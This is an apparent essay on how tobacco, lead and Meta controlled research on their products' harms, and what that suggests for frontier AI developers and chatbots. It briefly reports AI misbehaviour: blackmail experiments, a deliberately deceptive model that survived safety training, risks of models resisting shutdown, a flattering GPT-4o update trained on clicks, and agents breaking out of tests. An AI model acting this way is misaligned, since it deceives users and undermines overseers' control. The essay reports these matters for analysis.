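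In 1970, Philip Morris bought a German laboratory, where scientists found that the smoke drifting off a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke the smoker inhales. The company never published that finding, though it did publish a study linking lung cancer to green tea.

Bero and a colleague later examined 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. The odds that a review would find the smoke harmless were 88 times as high if the tobacco industry had sponsored it. The margin of error is wide, from 16 to 477, but even 16 would be a large difference. The reviews' quality scores did not predict their conclusions, so a reader who checked only the methods could have missed the problem. Tobacco in Australia cites a count of tobacco papers in one toxicology journal. Of those with industry-affiliated authors, 76% drew conclusions that favoured the industry and none drew an unfavourable one.

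The companies also tried to change what counted as proof. In the 1990s Philip Morris lobbied European officials to disregard any study that showed less than a doubling of risk. A large European study had found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by about 16%, so under that rule no amount of data would have been enough. Philip Morris was exploiting a real worry, because bias can easily produce small apparent effects, as it probably did in studies of mobile phones. But scientists deal with bias by improving the studies.

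The public learned most of this from whistleblowers and lawsuits. Insiders leaked documents in the mid-1990s, and in 1998 the companies settled claims by Minnesota and then by 46 other states, and released millions of pages. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, the larger settlement also dissolved three of the industry's research bodies. Two years later Philip Morris started a research programme that closely resembled one of them. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had formed a continuing illegal enterprise and banned them from re-creating the dissolved bodies.

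Forty-four years passed between the Frank Statement and the settlement. Bero points out that nobody has a comparable view inside most other industries, so it is hard to say how typical the tobacco companies were.

### Leaded petrol and Robert Kehoe

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted a petrol additive that would stop its engines knocking, and its chemist Thomas Midgley settled on a lead compound. In 1922 the Surgeon General asked whether anyone had considered the public's health. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that Midgley answered that General Motors had thought about it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

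General Motors then paid a government agency, the Bureau of Mines, to test the additive on animals. The Bureau had to send its drafts to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, for "comments, criticism and approval", and to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in its letters. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, refused to join the work and soon lost his contract with the Bureau. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey plant died after hallucinating. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau published its report that the animal tests showed no danger to the public.

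The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded gasoline in May 1925. It lasted less than seven hours, and he then appointed a committee, which studied 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers over seven months. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might produce a different result and insisted that the investigation continue. The Public Health Service never continued it, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all the research on the additive.

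Most of that money went to Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist in Cincinnati whose laboratory the industry had donated. Kehoe first compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same factory. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was normal and did little harm. Critics objected that everyone in the building breathed the fumes. Kehoe eventually accepted this and looked for unexposed people in a farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead in them too and concluded that it was natural, but their utensils also contained lead and may have been the source.

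Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, traces the lead industry's voluntary self-regulation to Kehoe's demand for hard facts about harm before anyone restricted the product. That rule is sensible if anyone can collect the facts, but only the lead industry had the money to do so. Kehoe may have been sincere, and he did change his method when critics found a flaw. The lead companies may have needed little more than a monopoly on research to mislead people, whereas the tobacco companies needed a conspiracy.

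An outsider broke this control over the evidence by accident. Clair Patterson, a geochemist trying to work out the age of the Earth, kept finding lead contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that modern people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their distant ancestors, so typical levels were far above natural ones. The journal asked Kehoe to review the paper, and he recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it.

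Men from Ethyl offered Patterson research money, which he refused. Afterwards the Public Health Service did not renew his contract, and the American Petroleum Institute cancelled another.

In 1970 the US government began funding research on lead in children. Two years later the National Research Council reviewed the evidence on airborne lead, but several members of its panel had ties to the oil and additive industries. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the Environmental Protection Agency therefore didn't rely on the report, though the lead industry used it in its publicity. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead going into American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%, something the lead industry had never given anyone the chance to observe.

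### Five questions for any industry

The two histories suggest what to ask about the evidence on any hazardous product:

- Who runs the studies and chooses what they ask?
- Who can stop a result from coming out?
- Who pays the outside experts?
- Who else can see the raw data?
- What happens to insiders who speak up?

Bad answers don't prove that a product is dangerous. They do mean that a lack of evidence against it is worth much less.

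### The answers for frontier developers

Companies that train the most capable AI models run most of the tests themselves. According to Belli (2026) in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, the developer picks the method, decides what counts as harmful behaviour, writes the safety framework and publishes the results, and nobody outside the company has to confirm them. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, notes that California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both rely mainly on this kind of self-assessment. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that it gets them right (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

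The results usually appear in a system card, a report that a developer publishes alongside a new model. In 2025, before SB 53 took effect, publishing one was largely voluntary. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published its card some weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model.

However, the AI companies often publish unflattering findings, which sets them sharply apart from Philip Morris. Anthropic's researchers published the blackmail experiments. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, from 2023, describes an Anthropic team deliberately building a deceptive model to test whether standard training would remove the deception. In 2024 the team reported that standard safety training had failed to remove hidden behaviour of this kind. No law required Anthropic to publish this bad result about its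 own methods.

Outsiders still can't tell what the companies leave out, and some companies have become more cautious about publishing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding some papers back for six months, and was most reluctant to release those that would help competitors or make its Gemini model look worse than rivals. That December, *Wired* reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI, complaining that his team was being pulled towards advocacy. Unlike tobacco companies, AI companies have a good reason for some secrecy, because a full account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen would help others design one. That is a reason to show dangerous results to a regulator in confidence, as the Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times recommends, but it doesn't justify hiding embarrassing results.

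Industry also pays many of the outside experts. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared how large technology companies and tobacco companies funded universities. Among computer scientists at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had taken money from the technology industry. That figure predates ChatGPT and does not show whether the money influenced opinions. The undisclosed company ties that Casper and colleagues found are more recent evidence, but they come from a single article. Somebody could repeat Bero's study on AI at little cost by comparing reviewers' conclusions about risk with their funding.

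Access to raw data is the weakest point. A researcher can study a social media feed partly from outside, but only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot, so researchers would have to ask users to donate their chats. Belli adds that access companies grant voluntarily can disappear, as academics learned when Twitter began to charge them for data in 2023.

Evaluators who do get access depend on the company's goodwill. When METR published its assessment of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. Ethyl had the same right over what the Bureau of Mines published. Unlike the Bureau, METR told its readers, and it said that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. OpenAI had also given it unusually good access, including to the model's written reasoning, so the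 condition may have been worth accepting.

Insiders now have some legal protection. In 2024 OpenAI had to drop exit agreements that threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic risk, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports. But the law protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and it counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who found that a chatbot was harming teenagers would have to rely on older laws. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

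Current and former AI company staff are speaking publicly about the risks. An Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). A colleague who still worked there put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. These were opinions, but a revelation like the one about the tobacco industry would need documents.

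### Why a company would announce that its product is dangerous

In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies swore before Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. AI executives behave differently. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

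When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, it devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also reports that the company told investors its models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted 38 pages to its own risks, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

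People who compare AI companies with tobacco companies can answer that admitting a danger is different from handing over the evidence. Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing* notes that the filing did not say how much Anthropic spends on safety research. The company had earlier said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety.

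A stock-market filing is also a poor guide to motives. American law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and a company that leaves one out can expect lawsuits if it materialises. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's lawyers would want the extinction paragraph whether or not its founders worried about extinction. Remarks that no law required, like Amodei's 25% figure, are better evidence of motives.

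The simplest explanation is that the executives mean what they say. Anthropic's founders say they left OpenAI in 2021 to build a company that put safety first, before they had anything to sell. Independent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton say much the same with less to gain. But the company keeps building, and it released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay urging a more measured pace. Its founders argue that leading on safety requires building advanced models. They could be right, but this is a convenient belief for people whose company may soon be worth over $1 trillion.

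Another explanation is that the leading companies want rules that protect their lead. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission until 2025, notes that Amodei pairs his apocalyptic warnings with a request for an antitrust exemption, so that AI companies can agree to slow down. Such an agreement may also preserve their market positions. She suspects that self-regulation will serve mainly to hold off government regulation, and the tobacco industry offers a precedent. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document shows that cigarette companies knew voluntary agreements didn't work and promoted them to head off binding rules.

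But Anthropic also backed SB 53, whose heavier duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company trying to burden newcomers would have wanted the reverse. Khan also has a position, since she would like the government to consider breaking up the AI giants.

The third explanation is marketing, since a warning that AI might end civilisation also suggests that it is capable enough to be useful. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating the risks to help his business. He replied that people can check some of his claims now, and that others will depend on the future. In the filing, the founders presented Anthropic as a company founded in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers, which makes the warning also a reason to buy the shares. Still,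 frightening the public is a risky way to sell anything, and Anthropic itself told investors that a serious safety incident could bring a public backlash and stricter rules.

These motives can coexist in one person, let alone one company. They do predict different behaviour, and some of it is observable.

| What to look at | If it is candour | If it is about favourable rules | If it is marketing |
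|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | As worried as the speeches | Much talk of rivals and regulators | Calmer than the speeches |
| Rules the company supports | Ones that bind itself, even alone | Ones that hurt newcomers or limit competition | Vague ones |
| Harms it publicises | Embarrassing ones too | Ones that justify restricting others | Ones that make the product look powerful |
| Costly decisions | Long delays and lost customers | Delays only if rivals delay too | Short, well-advertised delays |

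The third row is the best test available now, because a warning that chatbots harm lonely teenagers doesn't make the product look powerful. In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is hard to explain as marketing. But OpenAI published the estimate two months after the parents of a dead teenager sued the company, and alongside an announcement that the model had improved.

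The evidence that AI companies will accept losses to keep their commitments is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the US Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since the two clashed over military use of Claude. Anthropic lost that work by holding to its limits, although the dispute had little to do with extinction. According to the same report, Anthropic also sent staff to Washington to argue against an export control. Companies that want regulation in general often oppose specific rules, sometimes with good reason. How long OpenAI keeps withholding its latest model will be better evidence of its commitment than its announcement was.

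Nobody outside the AI companies has their internal documents. Lawsuits may eventually produce them, as they did for tobacco, and probably sooner than in that case, since Khan notes that several judges have already let cases against AI companies go forward. If the private memos describe much less risk than the companies' public warnings, the warnings will look like marketing, and if they describe more, the warnings were too mild.

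For now, candour seems the best explanation of Anthropic's warnings, mainly because its founders worried about these risks before they had a business to protect. Self-interest better explains some of the remedies that companies propose, so a reader can believe that Amodei is frightened and still want someone other than the companies to write the rules.

### The other side's interests

People who call for precaution have interests too. Bero expects public health groups to emphasise harm when they describe risks, just as companies minimise it. The American Cancer Society and a Californian programme on tobacco-related disease supported her own tobacco research, as she discloses on the chapter's first page. Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the history of leaded petrol, had himself shown that lead lowers children's IQ, and the industry had attacked him for it. His account of Kehoe is well documented,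 but we have only his word for what a DuPont employee admitted to him after a good deal of red wine.

Much of the money for research on catastrophic AI risk has come from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. Researchers who study AI catastrophe depend on donors who take it seriously, and some also have books to sell. A researcher who concluded that the danger was small might struggle to get another grant. The kind of count that exposed the tobacco reviews could test whether these incentives affect researchers' conclusions.

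Critics with a stake in the outcome are sometimes right, whichever side they are on. When the tobacco industry attacked the Environmental Protection Agency's draft report on second-hand smoke, the agency accepted the valid criticisms and improved the report. The industry could make those criticisms because the agency had published its methods and the studies it relied on. An AI safety group that exaggerates a published test can be corrected in the same way. Such a group usually has no test results or chat logs of its own to withhold, whereas a developer has many.

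## Using social media as a precedent for ignored research

Cigarette companies kept their research private for about forty years. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, kept some of its research from the public for two or three years before an employee leaked it to a newspaper, and lawsuits have since revealed more. A social media feed is also more like a chatbot than a cigarette is, because it acts on people's minds and habits. So Meta's record may be the best available guide to how AI companies will handle bad news about their consumer products.

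### The first warnings and Meta's own studies

It is hard to say when the warning lag began. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics described "Facebook depression" in a report for doctors, but it had little research to draw on. November 2017 is a better date, because by then the warning came from people who had helped build the product. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said publicly that its designers had tried to take up as much of people's time and attention as they could, and had understood what they were doing. Days later Chamath Palihapitiya, a former vice president, made similar remarks. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, later testified that he saw the headlines about Parker and did not look into the matter.

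That testimony comes from Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that lawyers for six American school districts filed against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. The brief quotes Meta's internal documents at length, but the lawyers chose the quotations, and Meta calls them cherry-picked. The table lists some of the studies the brief describes.

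| Year | Whom Meta studied | Result | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20,000 American Facebook users | 3.1% had severe "problematic use" and 55% had mild | Meta published the 3.1% alone |
| 2019 | 42,000 people in several countries | 12.5% had problematic use | Lawsuit |
| 2019 | 2,503 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 | One in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves | Leak |
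| 2020 | Facebook users who stopped for a week (Project Mercury) | They reported less depression and anxiety | Lawsuit |
| 2023 | 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in 12 countries | 20% of the teenagers on Instagram reported little control over their use | Lawsuit |

Meta counted people as having "problematic use" if they very often felt guilty about Facebook or unable to control their use of it, and it was also harming their sleep, work or relationships. The 2018 result is the clearest case of misleading publication. Meta told readers that 3.1% was an upper bound, although its own survey had put another 55% in the mild category. The company could have published both numbers and fairly argued that mild guilt about scrolling is not an illness.

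In December 2020, senators asked Facebook in writing whether it could tell if heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with more signs of depression or anxiety. The company answered no to both. A lawyer could probably defend those answers, because asking teenagers how an app makes them feel is different from measuring their use and symptoms. But a senator reading the answers would not have guessed that the survey of teenagers existed.

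Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left the company. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them in September 2021, and she testified to the Senate that October. The most quoted finding was that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Another internal document had a narrower version, that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. The company published copies of the research with annotations stressing its limits. Its objection to the most quoted version was fair, but one of the researchers complained privately that the company was "throwing us under the bus".

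Meta settled with the American states almost nine years after Parker's remarks. Britain and Australia acted a little sooner. British duties on platforms to protect children took effect in July 2025, and Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts in December 2025.

### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed an experiment, codenamed Project Mercury, that they thought would be much better than the outside research. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and to compare them with people who carried on. They brought in the survey firm Nielsen and intended to combine questionnaires with Facebook's logs and data from participants' phones.

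Meta ran pilot tests first. According to the internal documents in the brief, people who stopped using Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. Meta then halted the project, saying internally that media coverage of the company had biased the participants' answers. Nick Clegg, the former British politician who ran Meta's global affairs, asked whether media coverage could really explain the whole effect. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that if the company withheld bad results and they leaked, it would look like the tobacco firms.

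In Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the full record would show that Meta had listened to parents and made changes for a decade.

The flaw is real. Patients given a placebo in a drug trial don't know it, but people who give up Facebook know they have. If they have read that Facebook is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and then say that they do. The pilot also lasted only a week, and the brief's account of it omits the number of participants and the size of the effect, so an outsider can't judge how much weight to give it.

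Still, Meta's researchers must have known when they designed the experiment that participants would notice they were without Facebook. They could have asked people beforehand how they expected to feel, and checked whether those who expected to feel better improved more than those who didn't. Researchers run pilots to find problems like this, and most wouldn't publish one, so Meta's failure to publish the result is less damning than its decision to cancel the main study after seeing it. The documents in the brief can't show whether Meta would have raised the same objection if people had felt worse without Facebook.

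### The published deactivation experiments

Outside researchers had already run a similar experiment before Meta stopped Mercury. In a 2016 Danish study, about 1,100 people either gave up Facebook for a week or kept using it, and those who gave it up reported being more satisfied with their lives.

A stronger study followed in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues. They recruited 2,743 adults through Facebook ads and asked how much each would need to be paid to leave Facebook for four weeks. The main comparison covered the 1,661 who would do it for less than $102. The researchers paid a random group of them to leave before the American elections of November 2018, which freed about an hour a day for each person. Their overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to about the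 54th percentile. The economists estimated that this was 25 to 40% of the benefit of psychological treatments such as individual therapy.

Allcott then ran a much larger experiment with researchers from Meta, involving 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. In autumn 2020, some of them left their platform for the six weeks before the presidential election, while a control group left for only the first week. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reported little or no effect on political views, although Nieman Lab (2024) noted that leaving Facebook may have made people less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The emotional results came out in a 2025 working paper. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for those who left Instagram.

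Meta dropped Mercury, its own study, in 2020, but that autumn its staff took part in this larger experiment of much the same kind, which outside academics helped to run and eventually published. So the company did not simply refuse to investigate. But the results on users' emotions took more than four years to appear, and by then the lawsuits were well under way.

Dismissing effects this small could be a mistake, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 10% of people score badly enough to count as seriously distressed, scores follow a bell curve, and leaving Facebook improves everyone's score by 0.06 standard deviations. The distressed share would fall to about 9%, or a million fewer people among 100 million users. However, nobody has shown that everyone improves equally, and the average may reflect a large effect on a few people and none on the rest.

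### What nobody has measured about teenagers

These experiments enrolled adults, so they provide little direct evidence about 14-year-olds. The evidence on teenagers comes mostly from surveys. An expert for the school districts cited research in which three to six hours of social media a day at ages 13 to 16 was associated with a 60% higher risk of anxiety, depression and similar problems a year later, and more than six hours with a 78% higher risk. Risk that rises with exposure is one of the signs of causation Bradford Hill looked for. But unhappy teenagers may also spend more time on their phones, and researchers can only partly correct for that in survey data.

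Experiments on individuals also miss what happens when a whole group uses the same app. A girl who leaves Instagram alone may feel worse because her friends are still there, even if they would all be happier without it. In a study by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, American students wanted an average of about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks by themselves, but would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included.

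A study of Facebook's early days comes closer to measuring the effect on a whole group. Between 2004 and 2006, Facebook opened to American colleges a few at a time. Luca Braghieri and two colleagues compared students at 775 colleges before and after it arrived, and found that an index of mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook then had no "like" button and no algorithm choosing which posts students saw, so today's products could do more harm or less.

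Several experts doubt that the evidence is strong. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect of 0.08, which he could not distinguish from zero. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that he had included experiments lasting only a day or so, which mostly measure the discomfort of stopping. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in late 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, though it accepted that some teenagers come to harm. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the companies went further in court, saying there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental health problems.

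The companies' position is too strong. It is fairly well established that adults feel slightly better after a few weeks away from Facebook, even if expectation explains some of the improvement. The average harm to teenagers could be close to nothing or several times larger than the effect on adults. Earlier alarms about comics and video games are a reason for caution about claims of harm, as is how easily a worried parent can find an example. Meta was better placed than anyone to reduce the uncertainty because it had millions of teenage users, records of what they did, and researchers who wanted to run the experiments.

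### The verdicts and the settlement

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms for young users. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the total. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The companies pointed to abuse at home and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a cause of her problems, but the jury had to decide only whether her use of the platforms was a substantial factor in them.

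In the second stage of New Mexico's case, which had no jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay a further $567 million, most of it for treating the harm. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that this brought the total to $942 million. The judge also found that old laws limited what he could order. He cited Section 230 and the right to free speech as reasons not to order changes to Meta's algorithm, and a 1998 children's privacy law as a reason not to require stricter age checks.

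States brought the largest case. Their trial began in Oakland, California, in August and was in its second week when Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states and territories. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes the terms. Meta will pay up to about $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. The rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

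Teenagers will have a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts these restrictions. The daily limit will fall to one hour if rival companies join. According to WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), the judge approved the deal within hours, and the states will receive the money over ten years. Meta had earned about $16 billion in the previous quarter.

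An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents and can report concerns to the states. That would have been very useful in 2020. But the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and outside scientists may still not see the data.

The verdicts are not final. Meta appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July, after the trial judge refused to overturn it, and YouTube said it would appeal too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta has also said it will appeal in New Mexico, where the attorney general expects the process to take months or years. On 2 November Snap settled with two plaintiffs, which ended the next Los Angeles trial during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. YouTube has agreed in principle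 to pay school districts about $3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *YouTube finalising multibillion-dollar settlement with US schools over social media addiction claims*, but a majority of the districts still have to accept.

(A still larger judgment against Meta, $25 billion in New Mexico on 21 October, came from a different case. As Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, explains, it was about misleading Facebook users on matters such as privacy, misinformation and hate speech.)

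These sums are not a reliable measure of the harm. The Los Angeles verdict concerned one woman. The New Mexico jury decided whether Meta had misled people, and a company can mislead people about a product that harms few of them. The states' case ended before a jury could decide anything, and a company may pay to end bad publicity. Biedscheid's nuisance ruling comes closest to a finding about young people in general, but it covers one state and Meta is contesting it.

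The documents show that Meta had unfavourable findings about its products while the public, and senators who asked, did not. That holds even if the average harm to teenagers turns out to be tiny. A reader can be confident that the company withheld evidence and still be unsure how much difference the evidence would have made.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they told it, including clearly bad decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two explanations within about a week.

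According to those explanations, OpenAI had added a training reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. It believed this had weakened another part of the training that had kept flattery in check. The usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version early seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway. It later said releasing it was the wrong decision. It also said it had not paid enough attention to how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The European Environment Agency's fifth lesson, to judge a technology by how people really use it, addresses this kind of oversight.

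Meta and OpenAI had the same problem. Clicks are easy to count, but a company that trains a product on clicks may end up with one that users like and that is bad for them. Belli thinks chatbots are repeating the social media pattern, because companies want people to keep talking and a flattering chatbot can reinforce a delusion. A company that resists this incentive may lose customers. When OpenAI retired an older, more flattering model later in 2025, some users felt betrayed, and the company temporarily brought it back.

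The difference is that OpenAI told the public the bad news within days. It deserves credit for that, although anyone with the app could see the fault, and it was easy to reverse. Meta's own chatbots fit the older pattern better, because the public learned about the problem from reporters. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) notes that Reuters obtained Meta documents in 2025 which said the company's chatbots could have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child.

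### Deaths, lawsuits and a missing experiment

The two best-known lawsuits, filed in Florida and California, concern the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Setzer died in February 2024, aged 14, after months of conversations on Character.AI. Raine died in April 2025, aged 16, after confiding in ChatGPT. Raine's parents say OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. He died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update it later withdrew, so that version can't have played a part. In November 2025 seven more families and users sued OpenAI. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which has business ties to it, agreed to settle with Setzer's mother and several other families.

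None of this shows how often chatbots cause such deaths. ChatGPT has so many users that some people who die by suicide will have used it, whether or not it contributed. OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning, but many of them may have been ill before they used ChatGPT. Chatbots could also save lives by sending people to a doctor.

Researchers have begun to measure the effect. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. People who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But the researchers randomised the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, not how much they used it, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

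The obvious next step is to run the experiment that Meta cancelled, this time with chatbots. A researcher could pay some regular users to give up chatbots for a month and compare them with users who carried on. The study would cost far less than the settlements. Allcott's first study shows that outsiders can do this without the company's help, though they would have to check that nobody had switched to another chatbot. Teenagers would need their parents' consent, and an ethics board would want a way to look after anyone who was relying on a chatbot in a crisis.

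### The rules so far and the two lags compared

American regulators have moved faster on chatbots than they did on social media. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure their chatbots' effects on children. A New York law on AI companions took effect that November. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind young users at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. From July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

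California's Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from minors unless the company could rule out certain harms. He said it might amount to a ban. Companies have made some changes themselves. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025, a year after the first lawsuit. Judge Biedscheid's order in August 2026 also told Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexual exchanges with its chatbots.

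| | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market launch | Facebook opened to anyone over 13 in 2006 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| First credible warning | November 2017 (or 2011, on thin evidence) | March 2023, after a Belgian man's suicide |
| First well-known lawsuit over a minor's death | January 2022 | October 2024 |
| First American rules or orders of any weight | 2026 | November 2025 |
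| Lag from warning | Almost nine years | Under three years |

The starting dates are debatable, and so is the end date, because nobody has yet shown that a reminder every three hours does much to help unhappy teenagers. Even so, the response to chatbots was much faster. One reason is that a victim's phone often holds the whole conversation, whereas it is hard to reconstruct which posts a teenager saw in 2016. Another is that the fight over social media had already produced experienced lawyers and embarrassed politicians. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which has sued Meta on behalf of many families, also represented Setzer's mother.

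A product that spreads faster can reach as many people in a shorter lag. Belli notes that ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, compared with two and a half years for Instagram and almost five for Facebook. OpenAI's suicide estimate implies ChatGPT had well over 600 million weekly users within three years of launch. If chatbots harm some small share of regular users, three years may have been enough to harm as many people as social media did in eight.

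### Why loss of control is a worse fit

The social media precedent supports early action on consumer chatbots because the two cases share most of their features. People use the product every day, a few of them get hurt, and the company has the records. Families can sue, and a judge can make the company hand over its files. A modest rule, such as a limit on night-time use, would also sacrifice little benefit, and a government could repeal it.

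Very little of that applies to loss of control. The Oakland trial produced its evidence because people had already been harmed and could testify about it. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, a lawsuit years later would be no remedy. There is also no obvious counterpart to Mercury, because there would be no unexposed group to study. And Meta already had a tentative answer in its pilot data, whereas probably no AI company has an unpublished finding that would settle whether more capable systems will turn against people.

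AI developers have records of smaller failures, such as agents breaking out of a test, and the social media case suggests how to handle them. Meta's researchers had the Mercury pilot results by September 2020, but the public first read about them in November 2025, because school districts had sued. An AI company's safety team could also see a worrying result and argue that the test was flawed, and nobody outside could check whether the team was right. An auditor like the one in the settlement, who can look at raw data without waiting for a lawsuit, would be worth having for those records, preferably with public reports.

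## Estimating what precaution would cost

An auditor with access to raw data costs a company little and its customers almost nothing. Other precautions cost far more, and much of the loss is in benefits people would have had if nobody had delayed or restricted the technology. Those benefits are hard to count because they never happen.

### Why it was often cheap to restrict a chemical

Most of the chemicals in the late-lessons reports had a few main uses, and engineers already had, or soon found, a substitute for each use. When the US banned CFCs from most spray cans, manufacturers switched to cheaper gases such as butane.

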